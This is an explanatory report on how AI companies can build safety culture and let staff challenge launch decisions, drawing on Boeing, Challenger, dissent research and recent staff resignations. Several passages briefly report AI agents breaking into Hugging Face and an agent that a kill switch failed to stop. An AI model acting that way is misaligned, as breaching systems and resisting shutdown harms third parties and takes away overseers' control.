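A review of Boeing found a disconnect between senior management and the rest of the organisation on safety culture. Many employees did not know the purpose or procedures of the company's safety management system, its formal method for finding and controlling hazards, even though the FAA had accepted it in 2020. Boeing had written the system's documents to satisfy regulators. The documents set out the duties of safety specialists but mostly only implied everyone else's, and they kept changing.

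Several of the findings about Boeing concern things that staff at an AI company also need to know. Boeing had reorganised the engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf, but the written procedures still described the old structure, and some engineers still reported to their former supervisors. Employees did not understand which of several reporting systems to use, and preferred to raise concerns with their manager. Boeing had detailed procedures for judging the safety of product decisions, but none for working out which business decisions affected safety. An AI company without such a procedure could choose a launch date without anyone checking whether it affects safety.

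Boeing also required everyone to take a course on the safety system in 2021, 2022 and 2023. It counted how many people completed the course but did not measure whether they could apply what it taught. The panel did see progress. The 2021 course was academic, while the 2023 course used scenarios. The panel also found that a programme that taught volunteers to explain the system to their own work areas was working well.

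The review panel made 53 recommendations. It said Boeing should explain safety in the vocabulary of each trade, measure how well staff at each site understand it, and simplify the documents with help from the unions. It also said leaders should run regular surveys and report on the resulting corrections until they are complete. FAA's *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024) states that the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations.

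The panel's evidence is imprecise because it relied mainly on qualitative methods and wrote of "many" employees or "a majority" without giving figures. Some interviewees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand, which may have made them more guarded. The panel also did not test whether aircraft are safer when staff understand the procedures. Still, it drew on interviews, union surveys and the documents themselves, so its finding that many staff did not understand the system is probably right.

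The panel took its idea of culture from the psychologist James Reason, who wrote in 1997 that a company could make the components of a safety culture and assemble them, a claim Kroll and colleagues would object to. Boeing adopted Reason's five components and kept his names for them, such as "just culture" and "informed culture", which confused its employees. Some of them could still point to things they did every day that fitted two of the components, so it seems better to teach the tasks and leave out the theory. An AI company could run the Saturday example as an unannounced exercise and count how many people did the right thing. Leaders would learn more from that count than from a completion rate.

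### Why staff may not believe the framework

Employees who know the procedure may still doubt that leaders will follow it. Boeing staff in all kinds of jobs told the panel that they were unsure whether the new safety system would last.

Economists have found a similar gap between the values companies declare and what employees see. Some 85% of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, have a section on corporate culture on their websites, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014). The study behind that figure, *The value of corporate culture* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2015), found that the values a company proclaims appear to be irrelevant to its performance. Performance was stronger where employees saw top managers as trustworthy and ethical, according to surveys that the Great Place to Work Institute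 runs at more than 1,000 American firms (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). An early draft of the study, *The Value of Corporate Values* (Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales, 2011), reported that advertised values did not correlate with those that the firm's own managers held.

The data come from one point in time, so success may have made employees think better of their bosses, as Klein (2013) points out in *Guiso, Sapienza, and Zingales on Corporate Culture*. Guiso and his co-authors tried to separate out this halo effect but could not establish which caused which. They also measured business performance, not safety. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* later gave some support to their result on advertised values. It studied nearly 700 large companies and, according to getAbstract's summary, found no positive link between the values companies announced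 and how well employees thought the companies practised them.

A safety framework is more specific than a page of values, so staff can compare what leaders do with what they promised. This makes the framework more believable if leaders follow it, and probably more damaging if they do not.

In *Organizational Culture and Leadership*, first published in 1985, the MIT organisational psychologist Edgar Schein described how employees infer leaders' priorities from what leaders regularly pay attention to and measure, where they put money, how they react to crises, and whom they reward and promote. He considered formal statements of values secondary and thought they worked only when they matched leaders' conduct.

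If the chief executive asks about the launch date every Monday and about test results once a quarter, staff can tell which matters more. They can also tell from the budget, for instance when product teams get computing power on request and assessors have to queue for it. In Schein's view, staff learn the most during crises, because they are anxious and watch their leaders closely. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra result had added urgency to its work on monitoring and containment. Schein would have expected its employees to judge that statement by the schedules and budgets of the following months.

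He based much of this account on his consulting work, and it is closer to informed observation than to a tested theory. Zohar's experiments with supervisors support the part about attention.

### What frameworks provide on training and communication

Training is not a prominent subject in the published frameworks. METR compared the twelve companies on nine common elements. These include thresholds, security and accountability, but not staff training or internal communication.

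Anthropic's policy specifies which safety documents staff may read, though it has no clause on training them. All full-time employees receive the company's roadmap of safety goals. At least 200 receive its regular risk reports in full, and everyone with ordinary clearance gets a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic asks employees to look for weaknesses in a draft report, and their comments go to the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer before those two approve the report. Since early 2026, staff have also been able to ask informally whether something might breach the policy. An employee who is unsure about a rule is more likely to do that than to file a formal report.

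Since May 2026, OpenAI has had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which meets a legal requirement in California and serves as the public summary of the framework that the EU's Code requires. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation of its approach. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* lists regular staff training among the new document's security controls, next to encryption and multi-factor authentication. If that is accurate, the training is probably about protecting models from theft and may not cover what to do with a bad test result. Two overlapping documents also risk confusing employees. According to the Boeing panel, Boeing kept its older safety processes running beside its new system, and employees had trouble telling the measures apart.

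Google DeepMind and OpenAI use the word "critical" for different levels of risk. In the extracts that METR reproduces, Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and a model reaches one when, without safeguards, it may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases existing risks, and reserves Critical for models that pose an unprecedented kind of threat. Engineers who move from one company to the other could badly misread an email about a "critical" result.

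Other frameworks differ in how much they explain employees' roles. Amazon's framework specifies that the development team applies safeguards once a model crosses a threshold. xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize", so staff must guess whether they are binding.

Companies may well train staff without saying so publicly. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched a draft of the Code's safety chapter, and for most measures they found relevant passages from at least five companies. An official who wanted to know what employees hear would have to ask for the training materials and for the staff surveys that Measure 8.3 suggests.

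### Telling a revision from a retreat

Even well-trained staff fall behind if the rules keep changing. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in the last six months of that period. Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is still developing, but employees will suspect that a company drops rules when they become inconvenient. Anthropic comes close to defining which changes would count as a retreat when it promises in its policy to try not to lower its roadmap goals simply because it cannot reach them.

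A changelog helps staff judge whether a revision changes the company's priorities or only its wording. Boeing revised its central safety manual between 2022 and 2023 and described the revision only as "Major Rewrite". In its safety policy, a separate document, Boeing replaced "we make safety our top priority" with "safety is our foundation". Employees who see both versions without an explanation cannot know whether safety is still the top priority.

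Anthropic's entry for October 2024 is much more useful. The company lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had made teams put frequent testing ahead of thorough testing. In the same month it disclosed that its latest assessment had been three days late, and that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The explanation is plausible, even though relaxing a deadline just after missing it looks like a retreat. The company did not need three more months to cover a three-day delay, and rushed testing would explain the missing techniques. Employees could also check the explanation later by seeing whether the next assessments were more thorough.

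In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the guarantee of staff access to its full risk reports. Everyone with ordinary clearance had been entitled to read them, but the new rule required only that at least 200 people have access. Anthropic said that some of the information had become highly sensitive and that the company was growing. Both reasons are plausible, but the change also means that fewer people can spot a mistake in a report.

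The largest revision, the version of February 2026, which also changed Anthropic's commitment to pause, has one of the shortest changelog entries. The entry is two sentences that describe the version as a comprehensive rewrite and link to a post. Anthropic (2026) discusses its reasons in that post. The main one, given in the policy's introduction, is that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. Employees can argue with that reason, but to find out which promises had been removed, they would have had to compare the two versions themselves. The list of versions on Anthropic's website offers marked-up comparisons for the smaller updates that followed, but not for this version. A table of old promises, new promises and reasons would have served employees better.

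In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework in two ways. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously said it would release nothing above "medium" risk. Under the new version, it would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. The first change may be harmless, since good safeguards can make a capable model safe enough to release. The second depends on what competitors do, and employees should recognise it as a response to competition even if they find the argument for it convincing.

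Timing affects how staff read these entries. A company can have good reasons to reduce a safety margin from ten to five, such as better tests, but few employees will believe those reasons if the entry is dated the Saturday when the model scored 43. Leaders who think the margin is too wide would do better to delay the launch and change the margin for the next model, before anyone has tested it.

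## How can leaders get staff to challenge risk decisions?

Employees who understand the framework may notice that a decision breaks it, or that it has missed a danger. This helps only if they speak up and their warning reaches someone who can change the decision. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, blame managers' incentives for much of the information lost on the way up. Managers at each level have an incentive to perform well and report good news, so they filter out some of the bad news. Senior leaders may then receive only a small fraction of the information they need and underestimate the risk, even if nobody has lied to them.

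### How much bad news gets lost

Suppose a warning has to go through four levels of management, and each manager has a 70% chance of passing it on. Each may seem fairly conscientious, but the chance that the warning reaches the leaders is only 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 24%.

If the engineer can also use a direct channel to the top, which works 70% of the time and does not depend on the managers, the warning is lost only if both routes fail. The chance of that is 0.76 × 0.3, or 23%, so the leaders hear 77% of warnings. Without the channel, each manager would have to pass on about 94% of warnings to achieve the same result. Removing one level of management instead would raise the share of warnings that reaches the leaders only from 24% to 34%.

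These probabilities are made up, and the result depends heavily on how well the channel works. If engineers distrust it so much that it works only one time in five, the leaders hear 39% of warnings. The two routes may also fail for the same reason, such as an engineer's fear of being identified. And the calculation doesn't account for warnings that are weakened before they reach the leaders.

Leaders cannot look into every odd test result, so they need managers to filter some of the news. This becomes a problem when managers hold back news because it is unwelcome rather than unimportant. Campos and colleagues therefore recommend several routes around the chain of command, including anonymous reporting, a senior risk executive who challenges decisions but does not make them, and an internal audit team that reports to a board committee.

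### The night before the Challenger launch

NASA's launch reviews also had four levels, from the contractors at the bottom to the associate administrator for space flight at the top. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) traced how a warning about the O-rings, the rubber seals in the booster rockets' joints, failed to get through these levels.

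In 1985, after one of these seals failed on a flight, NASA put a constraint on later launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, waived it for six flights in a row, and the two levels above him did not know. Mulloy testified that he had told everyone about the O-ring problem, but the commission found no mention of it in the several inches of paperwork for Challenger's readiness reviews.

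On 27 January 1986, the day before the Challenger launch, forecasters predicted a very cold night. NASA's managers discussed what the cold might do to the drains and emergency showers at the launch site, but nobody raised the O-rings. The forecast alarmed engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, and the company arranged a teleconference with NASA for that evening. Two NASA managers understood the first call differently. Judson Lovingood heard advice to delay and wanted to alert more senior people. Stanley Reinartz, the shuttle project manager, heard only questions that needed looking into, and decided not to inform the next level up.

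In a second call that began at 8:45 p.m., the engineer Roger Boisjoly explained that cold rubber might seal the joint too slowly. He later compared using cold rubber to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge. Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, Robert Lund, then recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the coldest O-ring temperature on any previous flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). But the evidence was not clear-cut. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F (24°C), and when NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he didn't have the data.

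George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at NASA, said he was appalled by the recommendation not to launch but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reasoning. Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the discussion lasted thirty. Jerry Mason, its most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and a colleague explained their objections again, using a sketch and photographs, but stopped when they realised nobody was listening. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, reversed the recommendation. Boisjoly testified that no engineer had spoken in favour of launching and that nobody had asked for his view on the final decision. Challenger broke apart the next morning, and its crew of seven died.

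Lund told the commission that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that it was ready to fly. That evening its managers accepted the opposite task of proving that the motor would not work, and they couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out that nobody could have proved that all the seals would fail, since five of them held.

An AI company could make the same mistake with a disputed test result. If the chief executive asks an assessor to prove that the model is dangerous, the assessor will almost never be able to. The Code instead puts the burden on the company to show that the risks are acceptable.

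Hardy's promise not to overrule Thiokol, the contractor, meant that NASA could launch only if Thiokol changed its advice, so all the pressure fell on Thiokol. If an AI company gave its assessors a veto, leaders could similarly press them to withdraw a finding instead of openly overriding it. Anyone who read the final paperwork would then think everybody had agreed.

Mason denied that NASA's comments had made much difference to him, and he and Lund remembered the final review as calm and rational. They may well have been sincere, since people can give way to pressure without feeling bullied. Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide. But NASA's top officials decided without knowing about Thiokol's first recommendation or the engineers' continued opposition. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that these officials would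 have launched had they known all the facts.

### What makes people speak up

Boisjoly spoke up repeatedly, but many employees in his position would have said nothing. Whether employees speak up depends partly on what they expect to happen to them if they do. Edmondson (1999), in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams*, surveyed 427 members of 51 teams at an office furniture maker. She asked them, for example, whether their team held mistakes against people, and how often it sought feedback and looked for ways to improve. Two or three managers from outside each team who received its work rated the team separately.

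Teams with more psychological safety reported much more of this learning behaviour (a correlation of .80). The same people answered both sets of questions, which probably inflated the figure, but the correlation was still .60 when the outside managers rated the behaviour. Psychological safety differed considerably between teams in the same company, much as Zohar and Luria found for safety climate. It was higher in teams that had the resources and information they needed and in teams whose leaders coached them, although the link with coaching narrowly missed statistical significance in one of her main tests.

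The survey can't show which came first, and asking a colleague for feedback on a chair takes less courage than telling a chief executive to postpone a launch. Edmondson also distinguishes psychological safety from cohesion, because members of a close-knit team may be less willing to disagree with one another. Team-building trips therefore don't necessarily make it easier for staff to object.

Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership behavior and employee voice*, studied speaking up more directly, in a restaurant chain. According to Psych Safety's summary, *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, they surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts, then followed 223 shift managers for ten months. They compared transformational leadership, the inspiring style that Clarke also examined, with openness, which means explicitly welcoming what staff have to say. In the survey, both were associated with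 more speaking up. Among the shift managers, only openness was still associated with it once the researchers accounted for how much each manager had spoken up before.

Openness and transformational leadership had small effects, explaining an additional 6% of the variation in speaking up in the survey and 2% among the shift managers. Detert and Burris suggest that leaders may matter more in companies whose staff cannot easily find similar work elsewhere. AI researchers usually can, so the effect may be just as small for them. The links were stronger among shift managers with good performance ratings, so an open leader may still hear little from those with lower ratings. An open-door policy is not enough, because staff respond to whether the manager behaves as if the interruption were welcome.

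Employees who expect to be penalised for objecting may be right. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises three studies that Ethan Burris published in 2012. In data from 281 restaurants, staff who challenged existing policies were more likely to receive poor performance ratings, while those who defended the policies were rated more highly. The challengers may have done worse work, so Burris also ran an experiment. He had 45 business students and professionals read material in which an employee either challenged or supported a policy. They rated the challenger as less loyal, more threatening and a poorer performer, and were less likely to accept the challenger's ideas. An AI company should therefore not let the manager of a delayed product appraise the performance of the assessor who delayed it.

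### Real dissent and assigned dissent

A leader might try to avoid these penalties by appointing a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against the group's preference. The group still hears the objections, and nobody need take offence. Nemeth et al. (2001), in *Improving decision making by means of dissent*, tested whether this works as well as real disagreement. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of the experiment and a companion study.

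Participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation to award in an injury case. The researchers knew from earlier tests that participants would favour a low sum, and had written in advance all the messages that participants thought came from the rest of the group. In some groups everyone agreed, while in others one member argued for a high sum, either out of conviction or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and made the same arguments in both cases.

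Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a real dissenter listed the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held, so the exercise mainly made them more confident in it.

In the companion study, groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice of the researchers typed in scripted objections. Some groups believed the accomplice was disagreeing spontaneously. Others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Of these, some were told that the accomplice privately agreed with the script, some that the accomplice privately disagreed, and some nothing about the accomplice's own view. People produced more solutions only when they faced the spontaneous dissenter, and not when they faced a devil's advocate, even one they knew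 agreed with the script. One explanation in the account is that people engage differently with someone who is playing a part because they cannot change that person's mind.

Producing more thoughts and solutions doesn't necessarily mean making a better decision, and no boss was present in these experiments. But *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), a study of 201 employees and managers, points in the same direction. Groups of three chose between alternatives and could look for more information. Real disagreement within the group was better than a devil's advocate at keeping members from seeking only information that supported their preferred option.

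A devil's advocate may still be useful where people already disagree. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, asked groups to repeatedly divide money between two alternatives. Groups were less inclined to persist with a losing choice if their members had disagreed at the start and one of them also played devil's advocate. Perhaps groups spend more time discussing a real disagreement when someone has this role.

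A leader who finds that everyone supports a launch should look for someone who already has doubts, perhaps an outside evaluator or an engineer on another team. The Catholic Church used devil's advocates to argue against candidates for sainthood from 1587 until it abolished the traditional post in 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the journalist Christopher Hitchens, who had called her a fraud, to make the case against her. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but it had heard the case from someone who believed it.

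### Dissent procedures at NASA and the nuclear regulator

Inviting dissent depends on the leader's goodwill, which may run out the week before a launch. A formal procedure gives employees something to rely on when it does. NASA developed one after it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. Under its rules for managing space programmes, a person who disagrees with a decision may either support it anyway or ask for a formal review. A review has four steps:

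1. Both sides write a single document that sets out the facts they agree on, their different positions and reasons, and what each side recommends.
2. They send it to the next manager up, and notify the level above that.
3. The manager decides, and the decision goes into the project's records.
4. An objector who is still dissatisfied can appeal, if necessary as far as NASA's administrator.

If time is short, the two sides can present their positions orally and write them up afterwards. The joint document is the most useful part of the procedure for an AI company. Lovingood and Reinartz would have been very unlikely to come away with different understandings if Thiokol and NASA had first had to agree on a written description of their dispute.

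Before a shuttle launch in 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both put their opposition on record, because foam might break off the fuel tank, as it had before the Columbia accident. Michael Griffin, the agency's administrator, overruled them and explained his reasons publicly. The two officials chose not to appeal, since the crew could have taken refuge on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The shuttle flew safely, though one safe flight is poor evidence that Griffin was right. He did know who disagreed with him and why, unlike NASA's leaders before the Challenger launch in 1986.

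Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, have been able to file what it calls a differing professional opinion. Michael Peck, a former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, did so in 2013. He argued in writing that the plant should stop operating until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency appointed a panel of three, and its rules allow the objector to propose candidates for one of the places. After the panel reported, a senior official ruled against him. Peck appealed to the agency's top staff official, who turned him down in September 2014.

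Peck got a reasoned answer and a review by people outside his line of management, but the process took more than a year, and the plant kept running. An AI company may release several models in that time, so it needs much shorter deadlines and a rule that no model launches until the objection is answered. In 2016 seven of the agency's engineers went around the internal routes and used a petition process open to the public to ask it to act on a weakness in the power supply of nuclear plants, presumably because they did not expect the internal routes to be enough.

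These cases show that the procedures can get an objection to top leaders, but there are too few cases to judge whether the procedures lead to better decisions.

### A procedure for a model-release meeting

The hypothetical company with the June launch could combine these ideas in the meeting where it decides whether to release its model:

1. Before the meeting, each assessor writes a one-page recommendation without seeing the others'. The company keeps these first versions.
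2. The chair opens by asking whether the evidence is good enough to launch. Nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous.
3. The most junior assessor speaks first, and the chief executive speaks last.
4. Before the meeting ends, the chair asks each assessor by name for a final recommendation. Anyone who has changed their mind explains what new evidence or argument changed it.
5. Any participant can ask for an objection to go on record. The objector and a supporter of the launch write down together what they agree on, where they differ and what result would settle the matter.
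6. The decision-makers reply to the objection in writing, and the launch waits until they have.
7. The board receives the objection and the reply in full before the launch.

Junior staff speak first because advising against a launch is harder after the chief executive has called such advice appalling. The Challenger testimony supports this rule, but none of the experiments above tested it. The procedure includes a final round of questions because Thiokol's engineers spoke early but had no say at the end.

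Suppose the meeting takes place on the Monday after the model scored 43. A second run has since scored 38, and the company is considering a release to vetted users. The chief executive thinks the first score was a fluke, while the youngest assessor thinks both scores are too low because the team had no time to try its best methods. When they write down their disagreement, they see that they agree on both scores and differ only about the untried methods, which would take three days to test. The decision-makers now have to explain to the board why they cannot wait three days. They may have a good reason, but they can no longer dismiss the assessor's objection as general nervousness.

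The procedure takes time, and a board that received every minor complaint would soon stop reading them, so only objections that somebody asks to record reach the board. Directors may be unable to judge a technical dispute, but they can usually tell whether a reply addresses the objection. An employee who is afraid to speak in the meeting still needs an anonymous channel, and the board should see those reports too.

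### Rewarding a challenge that proves wrong

Most warnings about rare disasters will turn out to be wrong, or at least look wrong. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the test environment has a serious leak. If leaders praise only people who turn out to be right, the engineer has a 10% chance of praise for raising it and a 90% chance of having delayed colleagues for nothing. The sensible choice for the engineer is to keep quiet, even though the company would probably want to know about the risk.

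Leaders often never learn whether a warning was right. If NASA had waited for a warmer day and Challenger had flown safely, some people would have remembered Boisjoly as the man who delayed a launch over a risk he couldn't quantify. It is fairer to judge a warning by whether the employee had reasonable grounds at the time, explained them clearly and raised them early enough for someone to check than by whether it proved right.

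A mistaken objection can also improve the decision. According to the account in Spirituality & Health, dissent makes the majority think more broadly whether or not the dissenter is right. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, a researcher on dissent adds that a majority draws its power from being unanimous. Once one person disagrees, even mistakenly, others feel freer to say what they think.

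Leaders can reward staff for raising concerns without giving them money. If the engineer checks the test environment and finds no leak, the chief executive can tell the staff meeting who raised the concern, what the check covered and what the company learned. Leaders can also put people who have made well-argued objections in charge of later assessments. They don't have to reward careless objections, such as one that ignores a test the objector could easily have read about.

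### What the law protects

A company's own rules protect an objector only while its leaders follow them. California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models, took effect on 1 January 2026 and protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Developers may not punish them for disclosing information if the employees have reasonable cause to believe it reveals a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's transparency rules. A catastrophic risk is broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

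SB 53 protects employees who report concerns to the state's attorney general or a federal authority, and also those who tell their own manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. It therefore covers some objections in launch meetings that the Code's ban on retaliation does not. But it would probably not cover an assessor who merely thinks the safety margin is too narrow, or a product engineer whose job has nothing to do with risk.

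Large developers (annual revenue above $500 million) must also provide an anonymous internal channel. They must send the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports and the company's responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in the report. This is close to the direct channel in the arithmetic above, except that a report could take up to three months to reach the board. If an employee sues and shows that making a report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

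The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. Employees can also go straight to the authorities. They may go public if nobody acts in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to believe the public interest is in imminent or manifest danger. If an employee suffers a disadvantage after reporting, a court must presume it was retaliation unless the employer proves otherwise.

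Since 2 August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended this protection to people who report infringements of the Act. It covers far more kinds of employee than SB 53, but the report has to concern a breach or a reasonable suspicion of one. An assessor who thinks a lawful launch is reckless might not be protected. The directive also works through member states' national laws, so an engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on California's law.

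Congress could weaken that law. In late 2026 Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, criticised a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been privately promoting. By his account, the bill would stop states from requiring AI companies to publish their safety plans and tests, obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and would override most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the provisions on state law. SB 53's protections for staff might remain in force under such a bill, because they are in California's Labor Code, separate from the law's transparency rules. Even then, employees would lose one of their two grounds for a protected report, a breach of the transparency rules, because those rules would no longer apply.

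## What has happened when AI company staff challenged their leaders?

Successful challenges at AI companies rarely become public. If an assessor objects in a meeting and the chief executive postpones the launch, the assessor has no reason to resign or talk to a reporter. The known cases became public because staff resigned, signed an open letter, talked to reporters or lost their jobs. These cases show how leaders respond once a disagreement is public, but they can't be used to estimate how often leaders listen.

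### OpenAI's resignations and exit agreements in 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, both resigned in the same week of May 2024. The team worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI. Leike wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, replied that they would keep increasing their safety work to match the stakes, even if that delayed releases. In the passages Axios quotes, they did not address the complaint about computing power, which would have been the easiest part to check. OpenAI disbanded the team and spread its work across the company.

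OpenAI had also asked departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising it, and some feared losing shares they had already earned if they refused. That month the company said it had never taken back such shares and never would, according to Portfolio's *Visszavonta vitatott kilépési záradékát az OpenAI* (2024). It apologised, removed the clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, unless the ban on criticism applied to both sides.

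In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They said that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised staff for taking concerns to federal regulators, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reports. OpenAI denied ever having tried to stop staff from doing so, and published its policy for raising concerns a few months later, according to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*. The company's anonymous reporting line dates from April 2024, according to the web page for OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, so it was not a response to the row over exit agreements.

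The complaints about contracts led to changes that anyone could verify, while Leike's complaint about priorities led to assurances. This may be because a company can quickly delete a contract clause, but changing its priorities would mean taking computing power away from another team.

### Two resignations in February 2026

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay in February 2026. Scripps News reports that she objected to the company's plans to explore advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship troubles, and she thought a business built on advertising would be tempted to use those disclosures to influence people. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment.

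Mrinank Sharma, who led research on safeguards at Anthropic, resigned at about the same time. He wrote in a public letter that "the world is in peril" and that it was hard to ensure that an organisation's principles really guided its actions. Scripps News reports no response from Anthropic and no change at either company.

Hitzig's complaint was specific, but it concerned a business model and mostly falls outside systemic risk. Sharma complained about risk culture but named no particular decision in the quoted passages, so Anthropic's leaders could neither correct what he objected to nor show that he was mistaken.

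### The pacing letter and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to slow the development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Jasmine Wang, a safety researcher at OpenAI, had coined the term "pacing", according to a later letter by her and two colleagues, which is described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

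Wang counted 1,386 signatories, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8 to 10% of staff at the leading companies. The blogger thezvi quotes her post in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. If her guess is right, these companies employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people, and at least nine in ten did not sign. Some must have disagreed with the letter, while others may not have seen it or may have feared for their careers. The number of signatories gave them some protection, because a company can hardly punish hundreds of its own researchers at once.

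Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned on 8 September and posted that OpenAI and Anthropic were "gambling with our lives". A New York Times report carried by the Irish Times, which drew on a dozen employees of four companies, described the reaction. One Anthropic employee wrote in a group chat that Coxon had only said publicly what they had all been saying. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher still at Anthropic, posted that he saw a greater than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, by the Axios reporter Curi (2026), says that several other colleagues endorsed Coxon's concerns.

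Neither report suggests that Anthropic punished any of them, which is some evidence that its employees can criticise it openly. But it took a resignation to bring out the criticism. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, a group that lobbies for regulation, told the New York Times that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming alarmist.

Leaders responded within days. Altman told an OpenAI staff meeting that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower progress in AI capabilities, and Altman quickly agreed. The most concrete result was Altman's statement that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

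Staff probably influenced the timing, since Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. But leaders also had the break-in at Hugging Face to respond to, and members of Congress were demanding action. Altman's offer depended on what rivals did. A chief executive can sincerely agree with employees on that condition and still keep to the launch schedule until another company acts. Both companies were planning to go public within a year, feared that an agreement to slow down might breach antitrust law, and worried about Chinese competitors.

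Some employees therefore started to organise. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers jointly hold their companies to safety commitments. She asked people thinking of resigning to consider how they could use their leverage if they stayed.

### David Robinson's essay

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its models, left the company around the end of September 2026 after more than three years. In an essay for The Atlantic, he called its safety culture "broken". According to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, his main objection is that OpenAI deals with problems only once they appear. His examples were the Hugging Face break-in and a later incident in which a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent.

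Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* quotes his view that OpenAI was not taking enough care as it "springs from one launch to the next".

OpenAI has long argued for the opposite approach. It releases its technology to many people early so that flaws come to light quickly. This works for flaws that first appear as small, reversible failures, and it may reveal more of them than testing would. It doesn't work if the first serious failure is irreversible, as Robinson thinks a loss of control over AI could be. He and OpenAI therefore disagree mainly about whether smaller warnings will come before serious failures. The Hugging Face break-in supports both sides to some extent,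 since it was a warning OpenAI could learn from, but it also harmed another company.

Robinson's job gave him a good view of how rushed the work was before each launch, but he is only one witness, and the people who built the safeguards may see things differently. According to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026), OpenAI said at about that time that it was working more with independent evaluators and strengthening its monitoring of AI during training. OpenAI did not present this as a reply to Robinson.

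Robinson thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but found this nearly impossible because the company moved so fast. An objection procedure as slow as the nuclear regulator's would fail for the same reason.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

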